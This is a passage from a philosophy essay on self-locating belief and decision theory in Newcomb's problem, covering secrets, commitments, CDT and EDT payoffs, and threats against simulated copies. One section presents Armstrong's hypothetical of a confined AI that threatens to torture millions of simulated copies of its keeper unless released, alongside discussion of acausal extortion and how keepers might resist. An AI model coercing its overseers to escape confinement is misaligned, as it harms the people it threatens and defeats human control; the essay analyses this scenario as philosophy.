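If he is right, no predictor can make an exact copy of the woman. But she can't rule out being an inexact copy, because such a copy could know the same physics and reason in the same way. It would be wrong to infer that it was the original from the fact that it wasn't an exact copy of anyone. Neal guesses that a predictor could produce a conscious being of this kind, similar to the participant but not identical.

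To rule out being an inexact copy, she would have to notice something in herself that such a copy would lack. Freebits are poor candidates. Aaronson compares them to myelin, which speeds up signals between neurons, saying he wouldn't call either one the "true essence" of a person, and nobody can tell by introspection whether their neurons have myelin.

Her diary word is an even poorer candidate. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain stores information classically at the scale that matters most to neuroscience. A predictor could therefore copy "marzipan" even if it couldn't copy her freebits.

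The predictor's record also limits how much these states could matter. If they often decided how many boxes people take, the predictor would often be wrong. So if it is almost never wrong, its copies are accurate enough to predict this choice, even without those states.

If physics gave her good reason to believe that no computer could run anything enough like her to wonder about the boxes, she could conclude that she wasn't a simulation. But someone without any secrets could draw the same conclusion from the same physics.

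### A witness with a record

The random string failed as a test because the woman had nothing to compare it with. Suppose a friend joins her after the scan, watches her toss the coin twenty times, writes down the results and goes home. He now has a record of the original's secret outside the predictor's computer. Later, someone who might be the original or the copy phones him and reads out a string. He truthfully says whether it matches his notes.

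Assume that the original always reads her string correctly and that the copy matches it with probability q. If the caller starts with a credence of 1/2 that she is the original, Bayes' rule gives:

- credence after a match = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

| How the copy might match | q | Credence in being the original after a match |
|---|---|---|
| It always has the same secret | 1 | 50% |
| It has a very good copy of a stored word | 0.99 | 50.25% |
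| It guesses from 100 equally likely words | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| It guesses twenty random bits | 1/1,048,576 | 99.9999% |

In the last case, the chance that she is the copy falls to about one in a million. The friend can make the same calculation about his caller, so the string can prove who she is to others as well as to herself. With nine copies instead of one, her credence after a match that she is the original would be 1/(1 + 9q), and the chance that she was a copy would still be only about 1 in 116,500.

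If originals never make mistakes, a mismatch proves that the caller is the copy. If 2% of originals misread their string, a caller whose string doesn't match still has about a 2% chance of being the original.

The value of q depends on both the secret and the predictor. If the woman had told her friend "marzipan" years ago, the word would be good evidence against a copy built from interviews and school records, but almost worthless against one based on a brain scan. A random string drawn after the scan works against both, but only once, because a predictor that overhears the call can give the string to its next copy.

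Physicists have proposed quantum money, banknotes containing quantum states that someone could verify as genuine but that nobody could counterfeit, because of the no-cloning theorem. If the woman carried such a note, the predictor couldn't make a second one for a copy to present, however closely it examined hers. The scheme isn't practical yet, because quantum states are hard to preserve for long. It also requires a real bank to check the note, since a simulated woman could hold a simulated note that a simulated bank would accept.

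### Sealing the secret in advance

A cryptographic commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, lets a friend hold a record of a secret without knowing what it is. Aaronson suggests that a predictor could commit to its forecast before the choice and open the commitment afterwards, proving that it knew without giving the chooser a chance to defy it.

The woman could commit to her diary word in the same way. One common method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. She adds a long random number to "marzipan", calculates the hash of the two together, and publishes it in a newspaper. To open the commitment, she reveals the word and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. A commitment needs two properties:

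- Hiding means that nobody can work out the word from the published string. Without the random number, someone could calculate the hash of every word in the dictionary and look for a match.
- Binding means that she can't later open the commitment with a different word, because nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose she publishes the commitment a week before the scan. She needs the random number to open it, so she memorizes the number or keeps it on a slip of paper, and the predictor records it along with the word. The copy can then open the commitment as easily as she can. Hiding doesn't prevent this because the predictor got the word from her brain, not from the newspaper, and binding doesn't prevent it because the copy doesn't need to change the word. Opening the commitment shows that someone knows what the woman knew a week before the scan, which both the original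 and the copy do.

An early commitment can still catch a bad copy. The copy that remembered "walnut" instead of "harbor" passed its own check, but it couldn't open a commitment to "harbor" published in a real newspaper. Here q is the share of copies that get both the word and the number right, which is close to 1 for a faithful predictor.

A commitment works much better if she makes it after the scan, to a string she has just drawn at random. The copy doesn't have the string or the random number, so it can't open the commitment. The random draw after the scan distinguishes the two women, and the commitment prevents the predictor from reading the string in the newspaper and passing it to the copy.

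### When the witness is part of the simulation

These tests work only if the friend or the newspaper is outside the simulation. If the woman can phone a friend, a thought simulation has to include him too. The simulated friend watched the copy toss its coin and wrote down the resulting string. When the copy calls and reads out its string, he correctly says that it matches his record. The copy hears "it matches" as reliably as the original does, so hearing it leaves the woman's credence that she is the original at 1/2.

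An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's post argued that physical commitment is impossible in a simulated world, because the simulator can wait for the choice and then decide what the boxes contain. It could also wait for the copy to reveal a string and then print a matching hash in the simulated newspaper. Aaronson replied that simulated boxes have to obey the same laws as real ones, at least as far as the simulated person is concerned. A faithful predictor would therefore not cheat in this way, but it wouldn't need to, because the copy can publish its own commitment in the simulated newspaper and later reveal the string behind it.

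The woman's confidence therefore depends on how likely she thinks a copy would be to reach a real witness. Let t be the probability that a copy's call would reach the real friend, and suppose that otherwise it reaches a simulated friend who always reports a match. A copy then hears of a match with probability tq + (1 − t). With twenty random bits, q is close to zero, so her credence that she is the original after hearing of a match is about 1/(2 − t). This is 91% if t is 0.9, 67% if t is 0.5, and 50% if t is zero. Tossing the coin forty times instead of twenty would barely change these figures.

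She could try to test the friend by asking him for a secret of his own, but she could check his answer only against her memory.

A predictor that wants to be right also has a strong reason to keep t at zero. If copies could reach the real friend, the original would hear that her string matched and the copy would hear that hers didn't. The two could then choose differently, as in Carlsmith's case with the messages on the wall. If a predictor has an excellent record with people who may phone a friend and would act on what they hear, the woman should suspect that a copy's calls never reach anyone real.

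## Choosing in Newcomb's problem without knowing which one you are

If having a secret proved that the woman was the original, she could plan to take both boxes if she had it and only the opaque box otherwise. The copy would lack the secret and take only the opaque box, so the predictor would put the million in it. The original would then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

That is only $1,000 more than she would get by taking one box whether she was the original or the copy. But if the copy passes the check too, it takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the original gets only $1,000. Let x be the probability that the copy fails the check, and suppose the original always passes.

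- value of following the plan = x × $1,001,000 + (1 − x) × $1,000
- value of taking one box regardless = $1,000,000

The plan is better only if x is above 0.999. If 99 copies in 100 would lack the secret, the plan is worth $991,000, which is $9,000 less than taking one box. If the secret is "marzipan", which a faithful copy always remembers, the plan is worth $1,000.

To be reliably accurate, a predictor must keep its copies from having a test like this. In Carlsmith's example, writing on the wall tells each person whether they are the simulation, so everyone can follow the plan, and the forecast is wrong for everyone who does. If one participant in ten followed it, the predictor's accuracy could not exceed 90%. So if a predictor is right 99.99% of the time about people who would happily take an extra $1,000, either its copies can't tell what they are or it doesn't use copies.

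A private resolve to switch at the last moment is the same plan without the writing on the wall. The woman intends to take one box until her hand is on it, then grabs the other too, hoping the predictor noticed only her intention. But a thought simulation runs until the copy has chosen, so the copy also grabs the second box and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

Resolving to switch only if she is the original doesn't help, because any test she can do in her head gives the copy the same answer.

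### The value of one box to someone who can't tell

Suppose the woman gives herself a 50% chance of being the original and wants the original to be rich even if she herself is the copy. Neal lists what the original receives in the four possible situations. The last row subtracts the payoff for taking both boxes from the payoff for taking one box.

| Your choice | You are the original; the copy takes one | You are the original; the copy takes both | You are the copy; the original takes one | You are the copy; the original takes both |
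|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Difference | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

The two-boxer's argument was that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor has done. That is still true in the first two columns, but in the last two her choice decides whether the million goes into the box. CDT therefore has to weigh the columns by their probabilities:

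- advantage of one box = ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

This doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on what the woman expects herself to do. Carlsmith's version of the calculation illustrates the second point. If she is 99% sure that both instances of her will take one box, one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505. If she is 99% sure that both will take both boxes, one-boxing is worth $505,495 and two-boxing $5,995. One-boxing is worth $499,500 more in each case, so a CDT agent who expected to take both boxes would switch to one-boxing.

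Taking one box can be better even if the woman thinks she is very unlikely to be the copy. If c is her credence in being the copy, one box is better whenever c × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − c) × $1,000, which means that c must be above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. Even someone who is 99% confident of being the original should therefore take one box. Halfers and thirders disagree about how likely she is to be a copy when a predictor simulates only some people, but with a 75% accurate predictor both put the chance far above 0.1%. The dispute over the right credence matters only to people with extreme views. Adlam would allow her to be 99.95% sure that she was the original, in which case CDT tells her to take both boxes. If Weatherson let her credence range from 0 to 1, the calculation would give no answer.

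The same threshold applies to secrets. A woman who passes a check that copies fail with probability x should assign credence (1 − x)/(2 − x) to being the copy. This is below 1/1001 exactly when x exceeds 0.999, so passing the check leads a CDT agent to take both boxes in exactly the cases where the plan was worth adopting beforehand.

Under EDT, she also treats her choice as evidence about the other instance of her, which will make the same choice with probability R, the predictor's accuracy.

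- value of one box = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500
- value of both boxes = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $500,500

When the original and the copy choose differently, the original receives nothing if she took one box and $1,001,000 if the copy did. The woman is equally likely to be either of them, so the original's average payoff in this case is $500,500 whichever choice the woman makes. The $500,500 terms therefore cancel when the two choices are compared, and one-boxing is ahead by $999,000 × R. At an accuracy of 0.9999, that is about $998,900.

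Neal explains why this is nearly twice the CDT figure. CDT counts the effect of one choice, made by someone who may be either instance. Two instances make that choice, and if both take one box instead of two, the original gains 2 × $499,500, or $999,000. EDT also counts the effect of the other instance's choice, to the extent that one choice is evidence of the other. When R is 0.5, neither choice is evidence of the other, so the two theories give the same figure.

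In the ordinary problem, EDT recommends one box only if R is above 0.5005, but here it recommends one box for any R above zero. CDT makes the same recommendation, so this version can't settle which theory is correct. But Neal thinks it takes away one of EDT's main attractions. Many people feel sure they should take one box when the predictor is almost never wrong. If a predictor could be that accurate only by simulating people's thoughts, CDT also recommends one box in those cases. Neal thinks the right choice against a predictor who uses categories is to take both boxes.

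### Three copies and eight cents

A predictor whose simulations are slightly inaccurate might run several and predict the majority choice. Neal works out what happens with three copies when the participant deliberately randomizes, so that the original and each copy independently take one box with probability p.

- chance that most of the copies take one box: q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³
- expected payoff to the original: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p)

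If all four always take one box, the original gets $1,000,000. Her expected payoff is slightly higher when p is about 0.99983, its best value, which means each of them takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The extra $1,000 she occasionally gets is then worth about 17 cents on average. She loses the million only if at least two of the three copies take both boxes, and this risk costs her about 8 cents on average. Randomizing earns her about 8 cents more than always taking one box.

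The calculation gives the same answer from the inside. A participant has a 1/4 chance of being the original, for whom taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, but a copy's choice matters only if the other two are split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one box is therefore:

- ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at the best value of p, so she won't regret either result of randomizing. If she considered raising p slightly, taking both boxes would look better, and if she considered lowering it, taking one box would.

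Neal says that this refutes the idea that the original and the copies are one person who necessarily makes the same choice. If they had to act alike, they could gain nothing by mixing. Their acts can differ, as he says, but all four still settle on the same p, and the eight cents depends on that. Someone could still hold that they make a single decision about how to randomize.

The formula also implies that a CDT agent can end up with only $1,000. Suppose she expects all four instances of her to take both boxes. No single copy can then change the majority, so her choice matters only if she is the original. Taking both boxes is therefore better by $250 on average, and she has no reason to deviate. This can't happen with one copy, because a lone copy always decides what goes into the box.

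### A copy that cares only about itself

These calculations assume that the copy wants the original to win, but Carlsmith objects that it may not. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down as soon as the copy has chosen, so a copy that cares only about its own future gets nothing either way. If a selfish woman can't tell whether she is that copy, her choice matters to her only if she is the original. Taking both boxes would then gain her $1,000, so CDT favors both boxes by $500. Her copy reasons the same way, so the original finds the opaque box empty.

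Neal accepts that CDT gives this advice to a selfish chooser, but finds such a chooser implausible. The copy's thoughts are almost the same as the original's, and the copy is never sure that it isn't the original, so a complete lack of sympathy would be bizarre. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent. He argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me", and not about people who resemble me, should not care about their own future self either. Since every decision aims at future effects, such a person would have no selfish reason to choose one option over another.

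The argument about sympathy is stronger than the one about coherence. An egoist can say that she cares about her future self because she will become that person, whereas the copy will never become the original. Carlsmith regards this selfishness as consistent and understandable, and points out that decision theorists don't usually criticize people's goals. If CDT's case for taking one box depends on caring about one's copies, it doesn't apply to such an egoist.

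Very little concern for the original is enough to change the result, though. Suppose the copy values each dollar the original receives as much as k dollars of its own. If you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, taking one box is better when k × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, or when k is above 0.001. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies only if the copy would not give up a tenth of a cent to get the original a dollar.

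A password is no use to a woman that selfish either. She already chooses as if she were the original, because nothing she could do as the copy matters to her.

### Twins who play for their own money

Carlsmith's main case against CDT is a prisoner's dilemma with no predictor, played by the two deterministic software twins who could not make their whiteboards differ. Each can send $1 million to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. Because they always act alike, either both get $1 million or both get $1,000.

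Under CDT, each twin should take the $1,000, because its choice can't affect what the other sends and it gains $1,000 either way. It doesn't matter that a twin is unsure which one it is, because both have the same options and payoffs. The uncertainty mattered in Newcomb's problem because the copy could put money in the original's box and wanted the original to have it. Here, a twin that sends money gives it to someone it doesn't care about.

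Carlsmith calls taking the money "totally crazy" and argues that CDT wrongly uses numbers that the twin shouldn't believe. If a twin is 99% sure that the other will take the $1,000, CDT values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the $1,000 at $11,000. But a twin that sends the million is certain to receive a million, so it shouldn't expect $10,000.

He also considers twins who know exactly who they are. One might have a blue hat and the other a red one, or one might want to build utopias while the other, whose values the authorities changed, wants to make paperclips. He would still cooperate if their choices were closely enough linked, so his reason can't be that he is unsure which twin he is.

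Neal defends defection in a prisoner's dilemma between two human embezzlers, Alice and Sue, with the same amounts of money at stake. If embezzlers from one population pair up at random, cooperators end up with $1,000 less on average than defectors. He grants that cooperators might do better if the embezzlers came from several groups with different habits and met only members of their own group. But he would still defect in Alice's place, because she can't control which group she belongs to.

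That answer is harder to give for software twins. Each pair is like its own group, and a twin that decides to cooperate always finds itself in a cooperative group. It would be odd for the twin to treat the other's choice as something it has to plan around, like the weather, even if one insists that it didn't cause that choice. So Carlsmith has a strong case that uncertainty about who you are can't make CDT give the right answer in general. This doesn't affect the $499,500 calculation, which concerns people who care about the original.

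### One chooser in two places

Soares thinks there is no fact about which of two identical instances you are until they observe different things, so he would reject the question that "50%" answers. He compares the situation to tossing a coin in a universe where quantum mechanics makes both results happen, then covering it with your hand. Soon one person will have seen heads and another will have seen tails, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them you are before you look, because they have the same past. He thinks this is a mistake even if the coin is 99.99999% biased towards heads.

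If Soares is right, the woman can choose without any credence about who she is. She takes either one box in both places or both boxes in both places, so the only outcomes are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Soares thinks CDT goes wrong by treating "I take both boxes and my copy takes one" as a possibility. Neal gets the same $999,000 difference by adding up the effects of two separate choices, so with a perfectly faithful copy he and Soares disagree about how to describe the case but agree about what to do.

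Soares and Carlsmith both favor sending the million in the selfish twins case, but they differ over how to think about it. Soares thinks sending it is clearly better than taking the $1,000, since both twins will do the same thing. Carlsmith thinks the question of whether "you" are one twin or both soon becomes a debate about the best way to talk. That seems fair as far as the choice is concerned, because he can describe the twins as two agents who act alike and still conclude that sending the million is better.

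On Soares's view, the original and the copy stop being one person in two places once they draw different random secret strings. Which string the original drew then becomes a real question, but neither of them can answer it. The strings don't affect what the two choose unless they use them to decide, so each should still expect the other to make the same choice.

### Predictors that build no copy

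Aaronson answered the objection that good prediction may not require a copy, but only for people whose choices depend on private memories. Carlsmith raises it for everyone else. If the predictor relies on genes, for example, there is no copy for the woman to be, so under CDT she should take both boxes. Carlsmith would still take one. He adds that when he imagines the practice rounds, the possibility that he is a simulation plays no part in persuading him to take one box.

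His feelings about the practice rounds are weak evidence, since there can be good reasons to take one box besides the one that motivates a person. The objection is more serious, and Neal responds by accepting its consequence. He thinks people find one box attractive against a predictor who uses categories only because it is hard to picture how the prediction works.

However, he considers only people who know that the predictor simulates them or know that it doesn't. Someone who is unsure can use the threshold of 1/1001. A 1 in 500 chance that the predictor ran a copy of her gives her at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that copy, which is just enough for CDT to recommend one box. The advice to take both boxes therefore applies only to people who are almost certain that nobody simulated them. It is easy to be that certain if the predictor relies on bowling scores and library records, but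 it would be much harder with a mysterious predictor of the kind Nozick described.

Soares's argument for taking one box doesn't require the predictor to make a full copy of the person. His predictor, Omicron, works out only what the person's decision-making part will choose, so that part in effect runs twice, once in Omicron's reasoning and once in the person. He compares this to two people using separate calculators to check whether 7 divides 1,331. Both calculators give the same answer, although neither affects the other.

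He extends this to fallible predictors by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose the predictor reasons correctly about you 95% of the time and otherwise has a 50% chance of guessing right, which makes it right 97.5% of the time overall. Taking one box is better by $999,000 when the predictor reasons correctly and worse by $1,000 when it guesses. The weighted average favors one box by $949,000, the same as EDT gives for an accuracy of 97.5%. Carlsmith doubts that every predictor with a given accuracy can be treated as such a mixture. Soares agrees that some can't, though he thinks the approach works in most simple problems.

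This argument works well if the predictor reasons about how the woman decides. It is less convincing if the predictor looks up her bowling score, because doing so doesn't reproduce her reasoning, however well the score correlates with her choice.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a bolder reply, that whether you should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves. If the prediction is certain to match the woman's choice, she might treat it as an exact copy of her and give some credence to being "in the predictor's mind", even if the predictor simulates nobody. CDT would then recommend taking one box for the same reason as before. But the woman seems to have excellent evidence that she isn't the prediction, because she is wondering about a word in her diary and a prediction made from her genes doesn't wonder.

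### The policy you would have chosen in advance

Cooper and colleagues ask how closely CDT's recommendations, given such beliefs, can match the best advance policy, which is the one an agent would have been happiest to learn it was going to follow. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. A policy can also involve randomizing, as in the case with three copies. By their definition, CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere sees nothing to gain by acting differently on this one occasion.

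Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that when the only other parties are exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the best advance policy. The case with three copies shows why. If all four instances of the woman raised p slightly, the original's expected payoff would change by the sum of four effects, one from each instance. Under CDT, she considers the effect of only a single choice. Under thirding, that choice is equally likely to be any of the four, so the expected effect is a quarter of the sum. With one copy it is half, hence $499,500 instead of $999,000. Under the best policy, no small change would raise the payoff, so CDT gives her no reason to deviate.

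The same can be true of a bad policy, which is why CDT also permits all four to take both boxes. The theorem guarantees that CDT permits the best policy, but not that CDT will lead an agent to it.

The new results cover parties who resemble the agent without being copies. In the main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora faces the decision twice because she takes a drug that makes her forget the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea thinks Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then each time Theodora decides, she will stay silent with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

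The formula gives exactly the probabilities that would result if Theodora ran three copies of Dorothea at each waking, then followed the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. So although no one in this story simulates anyone, Dorothea can reason as if there were six copies of her and one original, with a 1/7 chance of being the original. CDT then permits three policies.

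| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these is the best advance policy, and the middle one is the worst policy available to her.

A model with a fixed number of copies can't reproduce every kind of dependence. In a second version, the formula for Theodora contains a square root, which no finite number of copies would match. Cooper and colleagues instead match only the effect of small changes in Dorothea's policy. Roughly speaking, the more sensitively Theodora's behavior responds to Dorothea's, the more credence Dorothea gives to being Theodora. In this version she gives 5/6 credence to being Theodora at one of her wakings. Cooperating gains her 0.6 on average if she is Theodora and loses her 2 if she is Dorothea, for an expected gain of 1/6. She therefore cooperates, which is also the best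 advance policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that such beliefs always make CDT permit the best advance policy if the other parties' behavior changes smoothly with the agent's and everyone's random choices are independent.

The approach can fail when a small change in your chance of acting abruptly changes the predictor's response. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance that you will drink from it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best advance policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow it, you conclude that the wine is safe. If you are the person holding the bottle, you would gain by drinking. If you are the prediction, your choice doesn't matter, since you expect that nobody will drink. CDT therefore tells you to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating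 belief can prevent this failure, as long as it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't arise.

It can also fail when the copy's random choices match the original's. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two boxes, or walk away. The predictor runs a copy of you and puts $3 in the box the copy doesn't take, or in a random box if the copy walks away. If you and the copy toss independent coins to pick a box, you win half the time and gain 50 cents on average. If your coins always match, you always pick the empty box, so you should walk away. But a CDT agent who expects to walk away can't stick to that policy, because it thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, which makes paying $1 for one a good deal. The woman would be in this position if she randomized by counting the letters in "marzipan", or by tossing an ordinary coin that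 the predictor can simulate accurately.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that the agent wants the same thing wherever it might be. Dorothea counts only the original Dorothea's payoff, even when she supposes that she is in Theodora's head. The theorems therefore depend on a concern for the original that Carlsmith's selfish copies lack.

Suppose that the twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors, so each can see which one she is. If each gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends that both defect, although their choices are as closely linked as before. A secret that showed each twin which one she was would have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues avoid this result by letting an agent give credence to being someone with different observations. But CDT could permit the twins to cooperate only if each kept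 some credence in being the twin she knew she was not. Such a credence is hard to accept as a belief, because it no longer expresses doubt about who she is and serves only to make CDT take account of the link between the two choices.

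## Threats made against copies

In Newcomb's problem the copy has nothing to lose, so a selfish chooser can ignore the chance of being one. A threat against copies makes that chance matter, because a copy that makes the wrong choice will suffer. Only the original can safely ignore the threat, so proof of being the original would be worth far more than the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

### Dr. Evil's ultimatum

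Elga's paper on self-locating belief takes its title from a threat of this kind. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) sends him a message saying that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and both men are now reading the message. The PDF will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

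Dr. Evil could reason in two ways. He might think that he and Dup are in the same state of mind, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and holds out, the PDF will torture him, and his plans aren't worth that risk. Or he might keep his belief from before the message arrived that he is Dr. Evil, and not care what happens to duplicates. Dup would be equally certain of being Dr. Evil, but mistaken. Elga accepts only the first line of reasoning and concludes that Dr. Evil should give each possibility 50% and surrender.

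The argument doesn't require anyone to predict Dr. Evil. If he is on the moon, surrendering gains him nothing. He should surrender only because he may be Dup. CDT also recommends surrendering for this reason, since Dup's surrender causes the PDF to spare him.

The password defence fails for Dr. Evil. He might recall the code that arms the bomb, which he alone knows, and conclude that he is on the moon, but Dup would recall the same code and conclude the same thing. Typing in the code would not help either, because the PDF controls Dup's surroundings and could build a panel that accepts it, or even show him an exploding Earth.

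### The AI and its keeper

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a similar threat with far more copies. An AI confined to a computer can communicate only through a text terminal. It tells its keeper that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will all start in the situation he was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and that it will torture only those who refuse to release it. Then it asks how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

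If there are exactly one million copies and the keeper believes the AI, equal credence gives him a 1 in 1,000,001 chance of being the original. A selfish keeper should then give in if a million times the harm to a copy outweighs what the original would lose by releasing the AI. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls it "somewhat unsettling" that Elga's principle favors situations with many duplicates of ourselves, and the AI's threat relies on this feature of the principle.

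If the woman with the diary were the AI's keeper, her password still wouldn't prove that she was the original. It looks more useful here than it did against a brain scan, because the AI has only a terminal and she has never typed "marzipan". But if the AI has somehow obtained a scan, its copies of her remember the word. If it hasn't, it has to invent their memories, and a copy with an invented password would still pass her own check.

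A predictor has to limit such inventions, because a copy that differs from the original may choose differently. The AI doesn't, because it only needs people who can't tell that they aren't the original. The woman might be one of these people and remember a childhood that nobody had. She can still reasonably ask whether a machine whose only information about people comes from text could have made up a life as detailed as the one she remembers. But that question concerns her whole life, including the parts everybody knows about.

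She also can't conclude that she is the original from the AI's use of the future tense. The AI says it *will* create copies if she refuses, which implies that none exist yet, but the copies hear the same sentence.

### False statements to simulated people

Armstrong pointed out more generally that a predictor that is supposed to be completely honest lies to the copy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor tells the chooser that it has already made its forecast, but when it tells the copy this, it is still waiting to see what the copy will do.

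He finds the same thing in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for a small sum. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a large one, but only if you would have paid after tails. To find out whether you would have paid, the predictor can simulate you after heads and tell the simulated person that the coin landed tails. This works only if that person believes it. A predictor that doesn't simulate anyone avoids lying, but it still has to work out how you would react to a false statement you believed.

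An honest predictor could say, "Either I am simulating you now, or I have already made my forecast." The Philosophy Defense Force similarly words its message to be true whether Dr. Evil or Dup reads it. It apologizes for not addressing its reader by name and describes both of them in the third person.

The keeper therefore can't use what the AI tells her about the time, or about when it will make the copies, to prove that she is the original. But if she is a copy, the AI has already lied to her about whether copies exist, so she has less reason to believe its threat of torture. An AI that she knew to be honest would have to word its threat as carefully as the one in the PDF.

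### Not caring about copies

Dr. Evil's second argument is the simplest defence that needs no proof of identity. It fails because he may be one of the copies he doesn't care about. His selfishness also works against him, since it gives him a strong reason to avoid torture and no reason to endure it for the sake of a man on the moon.

A keeper who cares mainly about other people is in a better position to refuse. Her release button affects other people only if she is the original, in which case pressing it may be a catastrophe. If all 1,000,001 instances of her act alike, refusing could lead to a billion years of torture in total, but eight billion people could die if she gives in. She might refuse even while expecting the AI to torture her, which would require her to care less about herself but not less about copies.

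### Doubting that the copies exist

Elga's argument assumes that Dr. Evil is certain the PDF is telling the truth. A keeper has no such certainty about a machine trying to escape. She can initially give very little credence to its claim that it made a million copies of her, just as she would to the idea that she is a brain in a vat. Once she accepts the claim, though, she can't use that initial doubt to show that she isn't one of the copies.

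How much doubt she needs depends on whether she follows halfing or thirding.

| Credence that the AI made a million copies | Chance of being a copy (halfing) | Chance of being a copy (thirding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50% |

Under halfing, the keeper's chance of being a copy is never greater than her credence that the copies exist. Under thirding, the AI can overcome almost any fixed doubt by claiming more copies. This is awkward for Elga, who defends the answer of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A thirder could reply that a claim becomes less credible as the number in it grows. A million copies suffering for a thousand years each would have a billion years of experience in total. If the keeper can reach the off switch in ten seconds, the machine would have to simulate about three quadrillion seconds of experience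 every second to finish before she gets there.

The AI might answer that it could escape some other way and torture the copies later, or that everything she knows about computers comes from a simulated world. The second answer requires her to believe that she is badly wrong about the world in general, so her default doubt applies again.

### Refusing as a policy

The keeper could also resolve, before she uses the terminal, to shut down any AI that threatens her. An AI that can copy her accurately will see that a threat would fail, so it has no reason to make one. She doesn't need to know whether she is the original or a copy, because they all follow the same policy. Unlike the secret she had hoped for, this resolve protects her only if her copies share it and the AI can see it.

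The forum discussion *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes a related argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2014 about Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew about it and didn't help to create it. He pointed out that punishing them would use up resources and gain the AI nothing. The same argument applies to the confined AI, because torturing copies after its keeper has refused to release it won't get it out.

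A policy of refusing works less well against a threatener that doesn't know about it or has already committed itself. The PDF never makes false statements, so it will torture Dup if he refuses, even though it gains nothing by doing so. A threatener might also commit to threatening everyone, including those who have resolved to refuse. The advantage then seems to go to whoever makes their commitment known first.

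An AI that threatens everyone has to carry out many threats if most people refuse. Suppose it gains G whenever someone gives in and loses K whenever it carries out a threat against someone who refuses. It benefits overall only if the share of people who give in is above K / (G + K). If K, its loss from torturing copies, is a hundredth of G, the value of being released, that share is 1 in 101, or about 1%. A refuser may therefore suffer because a few other people are known to give in.

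The hardest part is keeping the resolve to refuse. A selfish CDT agent who believes the threat expects that she will almost certainly be tortured if she refuses, and a resolution she made last week doesn't change that. She needs either a way to bind herself or a decision theory under which she should follow the policy that was best to choose in advance.

### A blackmailer who simulates you

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that whenever someone simulates us to predict our actions, we should be unsure whether we are in the simulation. This uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless", meaning closer to choosing a policy before you know your own position. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the same suggestion about the version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser can see into both boxes, and holds that it applies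 to both evidential and causal decision theory.

In one form of evidential blackmail, a homeowner has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost her $1 million. A predictor knows whether she has them. It sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would refuse. Otherwise it sends nothing. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't remove any termites. EDT recommends paying, because once she has the letter, paying would indicate that she has no termites. A homeowner who follows EDT pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where she has no termites and still has termites in the other 1%.

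Now suppose the predictor simulates her reading the letter whatever the state of the house. She cares about the original, but she may be the simulation.

| What she believes about herself | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is certainly the original | 0% | 100% | Pay |
| She may be the copy (halfing) | 1% | 1% | Refuse |
| She may be the copy (thirding) | 0.5% | 2% | Pay |

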